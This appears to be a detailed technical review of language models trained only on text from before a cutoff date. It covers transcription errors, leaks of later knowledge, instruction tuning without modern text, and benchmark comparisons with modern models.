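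Levine and colleagues measured the effect of transcription quality by training models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. For the same amount of computing, a model trained on conventional OCR text achieved 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, averaged over 63 tests. Cleaning the OCR text with regular expressions (simple search-and-replace patterns) raised the figure to about 70%. Their chart labels the measure "learning efficiency" without defining it, so 30% may not mean 30% as many correct answers. Still, such a large gain from simple cleaning suggests that builders could improve their models considerably without finding more text.

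A low error rate can be misleading if it covers only legible text. Kocur corrected a sample of the Polish corpus by hand and found errors in 0.68% of characters in the legible text, but 45% of the sampled passages could not be corrected.

Newer transcription systems use vision-language models, language models that also accept images. They are more accurate than conventional OCR, partly because they fill in unclear text with whatever their training makes likely. For a damaged newspaper advertisement, the conventional program Tesseract produced "Ste age Revs s may he found", while a vision-language model produced "Storage-Rooms may be found".

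That guess was right, but guessing can also introduce errors, and a system trained on modern text tends to guess modern content. Levine and colleagues found that vision-language systems inserted modern facts into their corpus. Date filters do little to catch these errors because the original document is old. The team is developing its own OCR system for historical text and plans to retranscribe the corpus with it.

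Conventional OCR output is noisier but safer, because it rarely invents a whole word or sentence. Cargnelutti and colleagues transcribed the Boston newspapers with both Tesseract and a small vision-language model, and released both transcriptions. Someone building a corpus could compare the two and discard passages where only the vision-language model produced a clear reading.

They also cut each scan into pieces, 56 on average, before transcribing it, because vision-language models make more mistakes on dense pages and sometimes get stuck repeating the same token. Running the small model on their own computers also saved money. They estimated that generating the same amount of text with a leading commercial model would have cost $250,000 to $800,000.

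### Wrong dates

The simplest way for later knowledge to get in is through a modern document with an old date. Kocur checked 3,978 Internet Archive documents against the archive's records and found 13 scans from its lending collections, which hold modern editions still in copyright. None of these scans could be identified from the date field.

Many documents have no usable date. Cargnelutti and colleagues could not assign a year to 32% of Harvard's records. According to an exchange on the forum Hacker News between vintermann and DGoettlich (2025), the builders of Ranke-4B drop a document if its source gives an uncertain date, and use the latest date if several are possible. This loses some genuine old text, but the caution is right if the aim is to keep later knowledge out.

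Serials, such as journals and yearbooks, are a particular problem because their dates in the Harvard catalogue tend to describe the lifespan of the whole publication, not the year of a given volume. Cargnelutti and colleagues therefore left serials out of their date statistics. Luo and colleagues filtered by each record's main date, which for a serial can be the year it began, so any serial that started before 1913 could bring in volumes from decades later.

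Luo and colleagues discovered this by tracing two of TypewriterLM's answers to their likely sources. The model generated the claim that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version generated the claim that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 abolished segregation, probably from the *Journal of the House of Representatives of the United States*, which began in 1789. The current version does not reproduce that answer exactly.

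For the economists' models, a dating error of a few weeks can be enough to let in later knowledge. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses documents from the US Federal Reserve, which publishes its minutes some time after each meeting. In the raw data, 28 files contained minutes stored under the date of a conference call, 3 to 66 days before the minutes were published. A model with a cutoff in that gap would have been trained on minutes that no investor had yet seen. The paper corrected this by excluding any file not listed in the Federal Reserve's own index of documents and release dates.

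### Later text in old works

A work dated before the cutoff can still contain later text. For example, a 1950 reprint of an 1850 novel may include a new introduction about the author's influence, or footnotes that mention later events.

*Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) presents a cleaned version of the Harvard collection, with 217 billion tokens and labels that separate the main text from material before and after it, such as forewords and indexes. The classifier that assigns the labels is 97% accurate. A builder can remove some later additions by dropping everything outside the main text. However, this also drops prefaces that the original authors wrote, and it leaves editors' footnotes in the main text.

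Scholarly editions involve a similar trade-off. Bodleian Libraries' *BodleianLLM* describes a project, running from September 2026 to August 2027, to train a model on Oxford's digitised collections, which it calls "editorially vetted". Such texts should contain fewer transcription errors than mass scans, but anyone using them for a date-restricted model would first have to remove the modern editors' contributions.

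Translations are harder to spot, because a catalogue may describe the original work and not the translation. One of Kocur's sources, the Polish online library Wolne Lektury, sorts works by literary period. Filtering by period let through 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. In all, 90 documents from this library were certainly later text, or 0.04% of the corpus. Counting every text whose translator or author lived past 1918 as suspect raises the share to 0.38%.

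Even the lower figure, 0.04%, could matter in a large corpus. It would be about 22 million of TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens, or the length of nearly 90 average Harvard volumes.

Libraries and scanning companies also add their own text. Scanned books contain ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and donor notes, and processing can add web addresses. Luo and colleagues remove these with hand-written rules. They report that TimeCapsuleLLM, whose training text ends in 1875, still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". The phrase reveals almost nothing about later history, but it is an easy-to-spot sign that modern text got into the corpus.

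### Searching for anachronisms

Since dates are unreliable, builders also search the text itself for signs of a later period. Levine and colleagues filtered out whole documents using a classifier based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For instance, "Second World War" is a 3-gram that would be very unusual in a book from 1925. Because the filter works on whole documents, it may miss a long book with one modern footnote.

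It is hard to list words that appear only in modern texts. Kocur abandoned many candidates after reading them in context. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press in 1914, and political agitators used the phrase "Polish People's Republic" between 1905 and 1907, decades before a state of that name existed. Kocur excluded any document that contained more reliable words, such as "Hitler" and "Gestapo".

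For less reliable words, such as "internet", Kocur also checked spelling. Polish spelling rules adopted in 1918 made the ending *-cja* standard, whereas many earlier texts used *-cya*. Kocur excluded a document containing one of the less reliable words only if at least half of the relevant words also had the newer spelling. Kocur did not rely on spelling alone because some publishers had used the newer forms long before 1918.

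Years mentioned in a text can also mislead. In one encyclopedia, the OCR software misread the printed year 1289 as 1989. Other documents did mention later years, such as one about a loan from 1908 with repayments until 1968. A filter that removed every text with a later year would delete some of the period's plans and predictions, which a forecasting experiment may particularly need. Kocur kept 249 documents that had several late dates but mostly old spelling, and published a list of them for others to check.

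After settling on the rules, Kocur read samples of the documents the rules were most likely to miss and found one more leak, a pamphlet about negotiations in the spring of 1920. The search for late dates was less effective because the earlier cleaning had already deleted the lines containing 47% of the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029, leaving fewer dates to find.

The talkie filter missed some documents. When someone asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie's answer named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several New Deal laws. Some details were wrong, such as the date of the Emergency Banking Act, which it gave as 1935 instead of 1933. Levine and colleagues attribute the answer to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in one place and to the 13-billion-parameter model in another. They also say that the larger model can give some details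 of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They are working on more advanced classifiers.

### Measuring surprise in bits per byte

Builders also test the finished model, for example by giving it descriptions of historical events and measuring how surprising they are to it. If the cutoff worked, events after it should be more surprising on average than events before it.

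The usual measure is bits per byte. It uses the quantity that pretraining lowers, −log p for each token, which is called the loss. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the losses for the whole description add up to L, and the description is B bytes long, then

bits per byte = L / (B × ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats into bits, and dividing by the number of bytes makes long and short descriptions comparable. Researchers use bytes instead of tokens because models may split text into tokens differently, while an ordinary English letter always takes one byte.

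For example, a 100-byte description with a total loss of 110 nats scores 110 / (100 × 0.693), or about 1.59 bits per byte. A model that had narrowed each byte down to three equally likely options would score about the same.

Luo and colleagues used this measure in HISTORY-EVENT, a set of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They gave each model a prompt asking for its opinion of an event, followed by the event's description and year, and measured the surprise of only the description and year.

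The date-restricted models assigned lower probability to text about events after their cutoffs. The average surprisal of TypewriterLM's base model was 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for events after it. The averages for talkie's base model were 1.14 and 1.61, and for GPT-1900's they were 1.46 and 2.04. TimeCapsuleLLM's average rose less, from 1.65 to 1.96. The surprisal of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model from Meta, changed little from decade to decade.

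For the date-restricted models, surprise began to rise shortly before the cutoff. This is probably because people keep writing about an event for years afterwards, so a corpus that ends in 1913 contains less about 1910 than about 1880.

These averages are good evidence that the models contain much less information about the later period, but they cannot rule out leaks. A model could have been trained on detailed accounts of a dozen later events without much effect on an average over hundreds. Some of the rise in surprise may also come from unfamiliar language. A description of a television broadcast or a computer network would produce high surprise in a model trained on text up to 1913 even if the event were easy to foresee, which makes surprise harder to use as a measure of foresight.

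Kocur tested vocabulary directly by putting words from the period and words from after 1918 into matching sentences. For the largest Polish model, the later words scored about 3.1 bits per byte higher than the period words. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap, so the later words were not harder to predict in general. This test shows more clearly whether a model has learned modern language, but not whether it knows a particular later fact.

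### Testing recall of later events

Luo and colleagues therefore also gave the models each event description in HISTORY-EVENT and asked them to explain the event and name the year. They removed 196 events whose descriptions contained a year, which left 2,148. They then asked Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a modern Google model, the same questions and kept the 1,744 events that it dated correctly and showed that it knew about.

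The same Gemini model scored the date-restricted models' answers in two ways. Strict scoring required the correct year and some correct information that was not in the question. Relaxed scoring required only the extra information. A correct answer shows knowledge if the event happened before the cutoff and suggests a leak if it happened later.

The table gives the percentage of events that each model recalled. "Self-Instruct" and "LIMA" are two versions of TypewriterLM with different post-training.

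| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | 1930 | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| talkie-1930, conversational | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| TypewriterLM, Self-Instruct | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| TypewriterLM, LIMA | 1913 | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
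| GPT-1900, conversational | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A model that cannot recall its training documents about the years before its cutoff probably cannot recall leaked documents either, so the apparently negligible leakage in every model may be an underestimate. Under strict scoring, TimeCapsuleLLM recalled none of the 394 events before its cutoff, so its score of zero for later events is almost no evidence about what its corpus contains.

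Recall scores depend heavily on a model's ability to answer questions, as the two versions of talkie show. Post-training raised strict recall of events before the cutoff from 2.9% to 34.5%, and relaxed recall of later events from 0.3% to 0.9%. Some of the increase in later recall could come from modern knowledge that entered during post-training. But a base model may also have learned a good deal that it fails to produce when asked, so its low leakage score is weak evidence that it has little later knowledge.

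A rough correction is to divide a model's leakage score by its recall of events from before the cutoff. This assumes that the model recalls leaked events as often as it recalls earlier ones. With relaxed scoring, talkie's conversational version recalled 0.9% of later events and 53.3% of earlier ones, which suggests that about 1.7% of the later events had leaked. For TypewriterLM's Self-Instruct version, the same calculation gives about 3%, even though its leakage score is lower than talkie's.

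These estimates rest on fewer than ten later events for each model, so the difference between them may be due to chance. They could be too low, because a leaked event probably appears in few documents and is harder to recall, or too high, because relaxed scoring can give credit for a lucky guess based on the description.

The test also misses leaks that builders have found in other ways. The conversational version of talkie scored 0.0% under strict scoring on 1,025 later events, although Levine and colleagues say that the 13-billion-parameter model contains information about the Second World War and the United Nations. In an earlier run by Luo and colleagues, it also gave 1933 as the year the New Deal began. A model may have learned about an event but be unable to give its year, and it may answer a question correctly in one run but not in the next.

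The choice of questions also biases the test towards events that are famous today, because it includes only events that Gemini had learned about. The test would not detect a leak about an obscure company or a minor election, which could matter more in a forecasting experiment. It would also miss leaked attitudes. Luo and colleagues point out that TypewriterLM may have picked up social values from after 1913, and that researchers would have to elicit particular answers and judge each one to find them.

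## How is such a model taught to answer questions without modern text?

A base model only continues text, so a user can sometimes get a fact from it by writing the start of the answer, such as "The capital of France is". That doesn't work for a request such as "Advise me on a letter to my landlord, in four sentences", because the model must first recognise the text as an instruction. Post-training teaches it to do this from examples.

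Most existing examples of questions and answers are modern. Levine and colleagues decided against using them for talkie because they would bring in later facts, a modern style and modern expectations of how a chat assistant behaves. A filter can catch an answer that mentions penicillin, but not one that opens with "Great question! Here are some key factors to consider" and contains no fact from after 1930. A model trained on thousands of such answers will learn to write that way. Luo and colleagues therefore think it isn't enough to remove later facts, or to ask a modern model to imitate old prose.

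### Talkie's three stages

Levine and colleagues began with old books that have a regular structure, including etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopedias. Such books are easy to convert into pairs of instructions and responses. For instance, a recipe's title can become a request and the recipe its answer. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) the base model on these pairs.

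Next, they generated prompts for other tasks, such as summarising a document or continuing a conversation. Talkie answered the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, judged the answers. The training method was direct preference optimisation. In its standard form, the method takes two responses to the same prompt, a preferred one (a) and a rejected one (b), and lowers

−log σ(β [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

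Here π is the probability that the model currently gives a response, π₀ is the probability from a fixed earlier copy of the model, β is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model becomes more likely to write a, compared with the earlier copy, and less likely to write b. Talkie's training was "online", meaning the responses came from the current version of the model.

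Sonnet's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 on prompts kept out of training. Sonnet also guided the training, so part of the rise may come from talkie learning to write what Sonnet rates highly.

Finally, Levine and colleagues generated conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6, a larger Anthropic model, and fine-tuned talkie on the better ones to reduce its remaining faults.

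This process left modern habits in the model. After the preference training, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters answered in "listicles", the list-style articles common on the web. If talkie also picked up a modern preference for balanced or cautious answers, that would be harder to notice than lists and would matter more to someone studying the opinions of 1930. Levine and colleagues accept that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. They hope to use date-restricted base models as judges once these are good enough.

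Willison concludes that the chat model "isn't entirely pure", and notes that Mr. Chatterbox also learned from conversations that modern models helped to write. He asked talkie for an SVG (an image written as code) of a pelican riding a bicycle. Talkie replied that one had been "generated in 1860" and described how the pelican sat on the saddle. Its post-training had taught it to answer, but not to say when it didn't understand the request.

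Post-training can also make a model worse on some measures. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions whose correct answers come from texts of 1831–1930. In one version of the test, a model succeeds if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than each of three to seven wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions of knowledge and inference, where guessing would score roughly 12% to 25%, talkie's base model scored 44.0% and its conversational version 25.1%.

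Luo and colleagues found, however, that the conversational version recalled far more historical events than the base model when it wrote its own answers. It probably still has the knowledge but now assigns lower probability to the phrasing of an old textbook, because it has learned to word answers differently. If so, researchers should measure probabilities with the base model and use the conversational version for interviews.

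### TypewriterLM's lexical grounding rule

Luo and colleagues tried to keep all modern wording out of the training answers. Under their rule, which they call lexical grounding, each answer is built from one passage in a pre-1913 document. Every word in the answer must be derived from a word in that passage or in a short list of function words, such as "the", "thou", pronouns and conjunctions. Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage.

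A program called a verifier checks every answer and discards any that breaks the rule. It mainly looks for exact matches, but because scanning errors would make it reject many good answers, it also rejoins words broken by a hyphen or a page break, separates words that the OCR software ran together, and allows some changes to word endings.

As an invented example, suppose a household manual of 1890 contains this passage:

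> To keep eggs through the winter, pack them in dry salt with the small end downwards, and set the cask in a cool cellar.

Suppose the question is how to keep eggs. The verifier would accept "Pack the eggs in dry salt, and set the cask in a cool cellar." It would reject "Store the eggs in dry salt to prevent bacterial growth", because "store", "prevent", "bacterial" and "growth" are not in the passage. All four words were in use before 1913, so the rule excludes much harmless language, but the builders don't need to work out when each word or idea first appeared.

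The rule applies only to wording, so "Eggs will keep through the winter in a dry cellar" would pass even though it leaves out the salt.

Luo and colleagues made two training sets in this way. For the smaller one, a language model ranked candidate answers by quality and by whether they made sense without the passage, and the researchers kept the best 1,000. Claude Opus wrote a question for each answer, and people checked the questions for knowledge from a later period. Another version of the set adds 30 longer dialogues. Half come from catechisms and literary works, including some by Lucian and Dickens, and half from parliamentary debates of 1853–1864, with the replies copied word for word.

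The larger set has 287,860 pairs. To avoid having a modern model write that many questions, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned their own 1913 base model on the 1,000 pairs in reverse, so that it learned to produce a question from an answer. They then used it to write questions for a large number of grounded answers, and a language model acting as judge removed pairs that made little sense.

They fine-tuned one version of TypewriterLM on each set, adjusting relatively few parameters to keep its language close to that of the old corpus. Contrary to their expectation, using the small set does not seem to have helped with this. Training on the large set left the model's average surprise at descriptions of events before 1913 almost unchanged, while training on the small set raised it from 1.24 to 1.96 bits per byte. This is probably because the model went through the small set 15 times and the large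 set only once.

### Instruction data for the yearly models

DatedGPT needs a separate instruction set for each of its twelve cutoff years, and Yan and colleagues start each set from web pages collected up to that year. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, rates the pages for quality and sorts them into factual knowledge, reasoning and creative writing. For a fourth category, format-following, a simple classifier first picks out pages that resemble well-formatted answers.

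DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger modern model, then turns each chosen page into questions and answers. It may use only content from the page and a list of function words, and a script removes pairs that break the rule. This leaves about 60,000 pairs per year. The rule is stricter than TypewriterLM's because it restricts the questions as well as the answers.

To train ChronoGPT-Instruct, He, Lv and colleagues filtered existing data instead of writing new instruction-response pairs (*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, 2025). They asked GPT-4.1 whether each conversation contained anything that first appeared, or only became important, after 1999. They told it to reject doubtful cases, and kept a conversation only if it approved with the highest possible confidence. That left about 425,000 pairs, which they use for every cutoff from 1999 to 2024.

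This method gives the model a wide range of tasks, but the answers are still modern. More than 67,000 of the pairs came from GPT-3. The difference in style may be small enough to ignore in a study of share prices that uses a model with a 1999 cutoff, but for a model with a 1913 cutoff, the same filter would leave the answers in the English of a century later.

He and colleagues acknowledge that their filter is imperfect. They tested each yearly model by giving it a list of three successive American presidents and having it name the next. The models were right in 67 of 83 cases from before their cutoffs and in none from after. This suggests that there were no large leaks of later text, but a model could pass the test even if it had learned many less famous facts from later years.

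*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* also relies on filtering. It started with about 742,000 existing examples, many of them about code or mathematics, and removed 11%.

### How well the models follow instructions

AlpacaEval is a common test in which a language model picks the better of two models' answers to each of 805 prompts. In an earlier draft of their paper, Luo and colleagues compared TypewriterLM with GPT-1900 on the 388 prompts that a model trained on historical text could plausibly answer. TypewriterLM won 43.4% of the comparisons after training on the small set and 45.1% after training on the large one.

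GPT-1900 was trained on answers that modern models wrote freely. It won more often than TypewriterLM despite having less than half as many parameters, which suggests that lexical grounding makes answers worse. However, the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a modern model that may have favored GPT-1900's answers because they sounded more modern. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* lists other known problems with such judges, including a bias toward longer answers. In one experiment, a program that gave the same irrelevant reply to every prompt got top scores on AlpacaEval.

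IFEval avoids this problem by using instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. The program does not check whether the response is true or well written. The strictest measure counts a prompt as a success only if the response follows every instruction in it. A looser measure also accepts responses that pass after small changes, such as removing the first line. GPT-4 scored 76.9% on the strictest measure in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023).

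To test models with older cutoffs, Luo and colleagues used 263 IFEval prompts that suited them. Talkie followed 22.6% of the individual instructions and GPT-1900 followed 15.4%. Luo and colleagues describe TypewriterLM as comparable with models that learned from modern models.

The economists' models allow a better comparison of training data because Yan and colleagues also fine-tuned two other base models on DatedGPT's instruction set. The table shows the results on IFEval's strictest measure for models with a 2024 cutoff. PIT is the model family from *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*.

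| Base model | Instruction data | Prompts followed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | its own, filtered from existing data | 18.7 |
| ChronoGPT | DatedGPT's, built from dated pages | 21.6 |
| PIT | its own, filtered from existing data | 19.2 |
| PIT | DatedGPT's, built from dated pages | 30.1 |
| DatedGPT | DatedGPT's, built from dated pages | 35.3 |

Both rivals improved, so restricting the vocabulary of the training data does not have to make a model worse at following instructions. Some of the gain probably comes from the choice of pages, since Yan and colleagues selected them for format and IFEval mostly tests format. Someone building a model from pre-1913 text has fewer such documents to choose from.

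AlpacaEval and IFEval can also give different impressions of the same model. ChronoGPT-Instruct won only 12.6% to 16.8% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with a Qwen chat model of similar size, depending on the cutoff year. He et al. attribute this mostly to Qwen's pretraining data, which was about 31 times larger. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* reports, however, that ChronoGPT-Instruct averaged 25.0% on four IFEval measures, slightly above the 23.5% for a Qwen model of the same size and generation.

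### What lexical grounding costs, and what it misses

A grounded answer can use only what one passage supplies. It can't combine two sources, explain an old term in plainer words from elsewhere, or give the result of a calculation that isn't in the passage. A model trained only on such answers gets little practice at these tasks.

This may help explain why post-training improved talkie's recall of historical events much more than TypewriterLM's. Talkie is a larger model trained on more text, so the post-training method can't account for the whole difference.

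Modern models still influence TypewriterLM's training data. Claude Opus wrote the first 1,000 questions, and the model that wrote the rest learned from them, so all of the data may reflect a modern idea of what people ask. Language models also chose which answers to keep. If they gave lower ratings to answers with attitudes now considered objectionable, TypewriterLM would have learned a milder version of 1913's attitudes, even though every word came from the period. DatedGPT has a similar weakness, because one modern model selects the web pages and another determines the questions about them.

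The verifier also depends on the source passages being dated correctly. If a passage from 1920 is catalogued as 1882, an answer built from it will pass. Luo and colleagues asked the version of TypewriterLM trained on the larger set about the International Labour Organization. It answered that a conference in Washington had established the organization in 1919, six years after the cutoff. They have not yet found where the model learned this.

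## How much weaker are date-restricted models than modern ones?

On the harder part of a grade-school science test, talkie-1930 answers 36% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model from Alibaba, gets 52% with less than a third as many parameters. Talkie is the strongest of the models with old cutoffs, so leaving out the last century of text seems to weaken a model considerably.

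Some of the difference has little to do with the missing century, though. These models have less training text, and scanning errors have damaged much of it. The text is also full of literature, law and theology, so it covers different subjects from the web. The test's questions and English are modern too.

Different comparisons isolate these causes. Training a modern model of the same size on the same number of tokens controls for the amount of text. Dropping or rewriting test questions controls for modern topics and modern English. Training models on different transcriptions of the same books, as in the talkie team's OCR experiment, shows the effect of transcription. Subject matter is the hardest to isolate, and the best evidence on it comes from models with recent cutoffs.

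### Scores on modern tests

Luo and colleagues gave seven base models two standard tests. ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, 2,376 easy and 1,172 challenging. HellaSwag has 10,042 short descriptions, mostly of everyday activities, each with four possible endings. The researchers compute the probability a model assigns to each option and count the most probable one as its answer. Guessing would score about 25%.

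| Model | Cutoff | Parameters (billions) | ARC-Easy (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.22 | 30.3 | 22.0 | 25.9 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 | 33.9 | 22.9 | 28.2 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 or earlier | 1.55 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
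| Qwen3-4B | 2025 or earlier | 4 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

Talkie does somewhat better than GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, but has eight times as many parameters. TypewriterLM matches GPT-2 XL only on ARC-Challenge, where the difference is not statistically significant. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign of "nontrivial reasoning capability", but it is weak evidence because both models score close to the rate expected from guessing. Someone guessing at random on ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions would do as well as TypewriterLM roughly once in a hundred tries.

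Among the models with old cutoffs, the bigger ones mostly score higher, but size and compute don't explain everything. A standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. This gives about 4 × 10²⁰ operations for GPT-1900, 6 × 10²¹ for TypewriterLM and 2 × 10²² for talkie. TypewriterLM used about 14 times as much compute as GPT-1900 and scored 4 points higher on HellaSwag. Talkie used just over three times as much as TypewriterLM and scored 14 points higher. The corpora may account for some of this, since TypewriterLM's is nearly all library books and talkie's is more varied.

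### Talkie and its modern twin

Levine and colleagues compared talkie with its modern twin, which they trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, to find out how much of talkie's weakness comes from its training text. The two models are the same size and were trained with the same amount of compute, so a longer training run can't explain the twin's advantage.

Talkie did about as well as its modern twin on tests of core language understanding and numeracy, but clearly worse on tests of knowledge. Removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 shrank the knowledge gap by roughly half.

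A model with a 1930 cutoff should fail questions about DNA or the Cold War, so that half of the gap is not a defect. Training the model to answer them would defeat the purpose of the cutoff. The other half needs explaining, because it comes from questions that talkie could in principle have learned to answer from its own corpus.

Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcription and the different mix of subjects cause the gap. Poor transcription could plausibly hurt knowledge more than language. A model can learn grammar from noisy text because every sentence is an example of it, but a particular fact may appear only a few times, and it is lost if the software garbles the name or the date. Their OCR experiment shows that transcription matters a great deal for learning in general, but not how much it contributes to this gap. A third model, trained on web pages with artificial scanning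 errors, would help separate the two explanations.

The twin may also have an unfair advantage, because copies of popular test questions circulate on the web and could be in its training data. Levine and colleagues themselves warn that such contamination makes language models look more capable than they are. Talkie's training data almost certainly doesn't include the questions, so some of the remaining gap could come from the twin having memorized them.

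### The same test in old-fashioned English

Removing anachronistic questions doesn't change the modern wording of the rest. Luo and colleagues used HellaSwag to test the effect of wording. They first filtered by keyword to remove examples that needed knowledge from after 1800, which left 5,362 on topics like cooking, fishing and looking after animals. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 move the examples to a setting before 1800, so "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". This produced 2,048 questions in the prose style of the 1800s.

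| Model | Original (%) | Modern topics removed (%) | Rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie-1930 | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |

Removing modern topics hardly changed the scores, probably because HellaSwag covers ordinary activities rather than history. Rewriting had a much larger effect. TypewriterLM rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, and Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, which put it less than two points ahead of talkie.

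On the rewritten test, the gap between TypewriterLM and Qwen3-4B thus fell from 30 points to 14. That drop overstates the effect of modern wording, because the rewritten test puts Qwen at a disadvantage just as the original does TypewriterLM. A fairer comparison tests each model in the English it knows best. TypewriterLM then scores 40.0% and Qwen 66.2%, a gap of 26 points. By this measure, modern wording explains only about 4 of the original 30 points.

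Even that figure is rough. The rewritten set is less than half the size of the original, so the two columns cover different sets of questions. Luo and colleagues also compared scores on the same 2,048 questions before and after rewriting, and the change was statistically significant for every model except talkie. But Claude may also have made the questions easier or harder in ways unrelated to their age. Talkie's score barely moved, perhaps because English from 1930 is about equally close to both versions.

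Even a tiny date-restricted model can predict genuine old text better than a modern one. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur measured how well Polish models predicted scanned documents from before 1919 that were not in their training data. The three date-restricted models, with 47, 107 and 349 million parameters, all predicted the text better, in bits per byte, than two modern Polish models, one of them far larger. The date-restricted models also kept to period spelling when continuing a text, which the modern models did only in part. Some of the advantage on the scans may be of little use, since a model trained on bad transcriptions also learns to predict typical scanning errors.

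### Models with recent cutoffs

The economists' models avoid most of these problems because their text was digital from the start and its English is close to that of the tests. DatedGPT is especially useful here because its twelve models differ in little besides the year of their text.

Yan and colleagues tested the base models with five worked examples in each prompt. Between the 2013 and 2024 cutoffs, scores rose from 48.8% to 54.6% on HellaSwag, from 67.2% to 71.6% on ARC-Easy and from 34.6% to 40.2% on ARC-Challenge. On PIQA, which asks for the more sensible of two ways to do a physical task, they rose from 69.8% to 71.3%. All twelve models scored about 25% on MMLU, a broad academic exam with four options per question. Random guessing would score the same, so MMLU can't be used to compare the models at this size.

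An earlier poster by Yan and colleagues described "clear improvements" as the cutoff advances, whereas the later paper emphasizes how similar the models are. Both descriptions are fair, because scores on HellaSwag and ARC fall by about half a point for each year the cutoff moves back, over a range of eleven years.

Missing knowledge is probably not the main reason, since school science and everyday activities changed little in those years. Web text may have become better training material. Later crawls could also contain copies of HellaSwag, which came out in 2019, but the score had already risen to 51.3% with the 2017 cutoff. This half-point rule can't reliably be extended back to 1913, because text from that period comes from completely different sources.

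These percentages also depend on how researchers give the test. GPT-2 XL scores 51.0% on ARC-Easy without worked examples and 59.4% with five, so DatedGPT's 71.6% can't be compared with talkie's 55.8%. Without examples, the conversational version of DatedGPT's 2024 model scores 52.0%.

*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* reports that researchers must give up "very little" performance to avoid lookahead bias. It attributes most of the apparent loss to scale, since earlier date-restricted models were small and had little training. Its own PIT models are larger and come closer to ordinary ones. The table gives their scores for the 2024 cutoff, tested without worked examples. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The average also includes two tests not shown.

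| Model | HellaSwag (%) | PIQA (%) | BoolQ (%) | ARC-Easy (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | Average of seven tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | 43.9 | 66.5 | 60.4 | 52.5 | 29.5 | 48.9 |
| PIT-1.5B | 64.3 | 76.1 | 61.9 | 49.5 | 30.4 | 53.8 |
| PIT-4B | 72.2 | 78.9 | 63.0 | 54.4 | 35.1 | 58.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B (Google) | 62.0 | 74.8 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 38.3 | 58.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B (Google) | 76.0 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 81.8 | 54.9 | 69.2 |
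| LLaMA-7B (Meta) | 76.0 | 79.7 | 76.8 | 72.1 | 44.3 | 66.1 |

PIT-4B scores nearly as high as Gemma-3-4B on HellaSwag and PIQA, but trails it by 27 points on ARC-Easy and 16 on BoolQ. Its average is slightly below that of Gemma-3-1B, which is about a quarter of its size. "Very little" is therefore too optimistic a summary, and the paper lists a remaining gap on tests that need more reasoning among its limitations.

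The date restriction can't explain the gap between PIT-4B and LLaMA-7B. PIT-4B has the more recent text, since its cutoff is December 2024 and Meta published LLaMA-7B in 2023. The comparison shows what a university team can achieve with a certain amount of compute. DatedGPT's yearly scores are better evidence of how an early cutoff affects performance.

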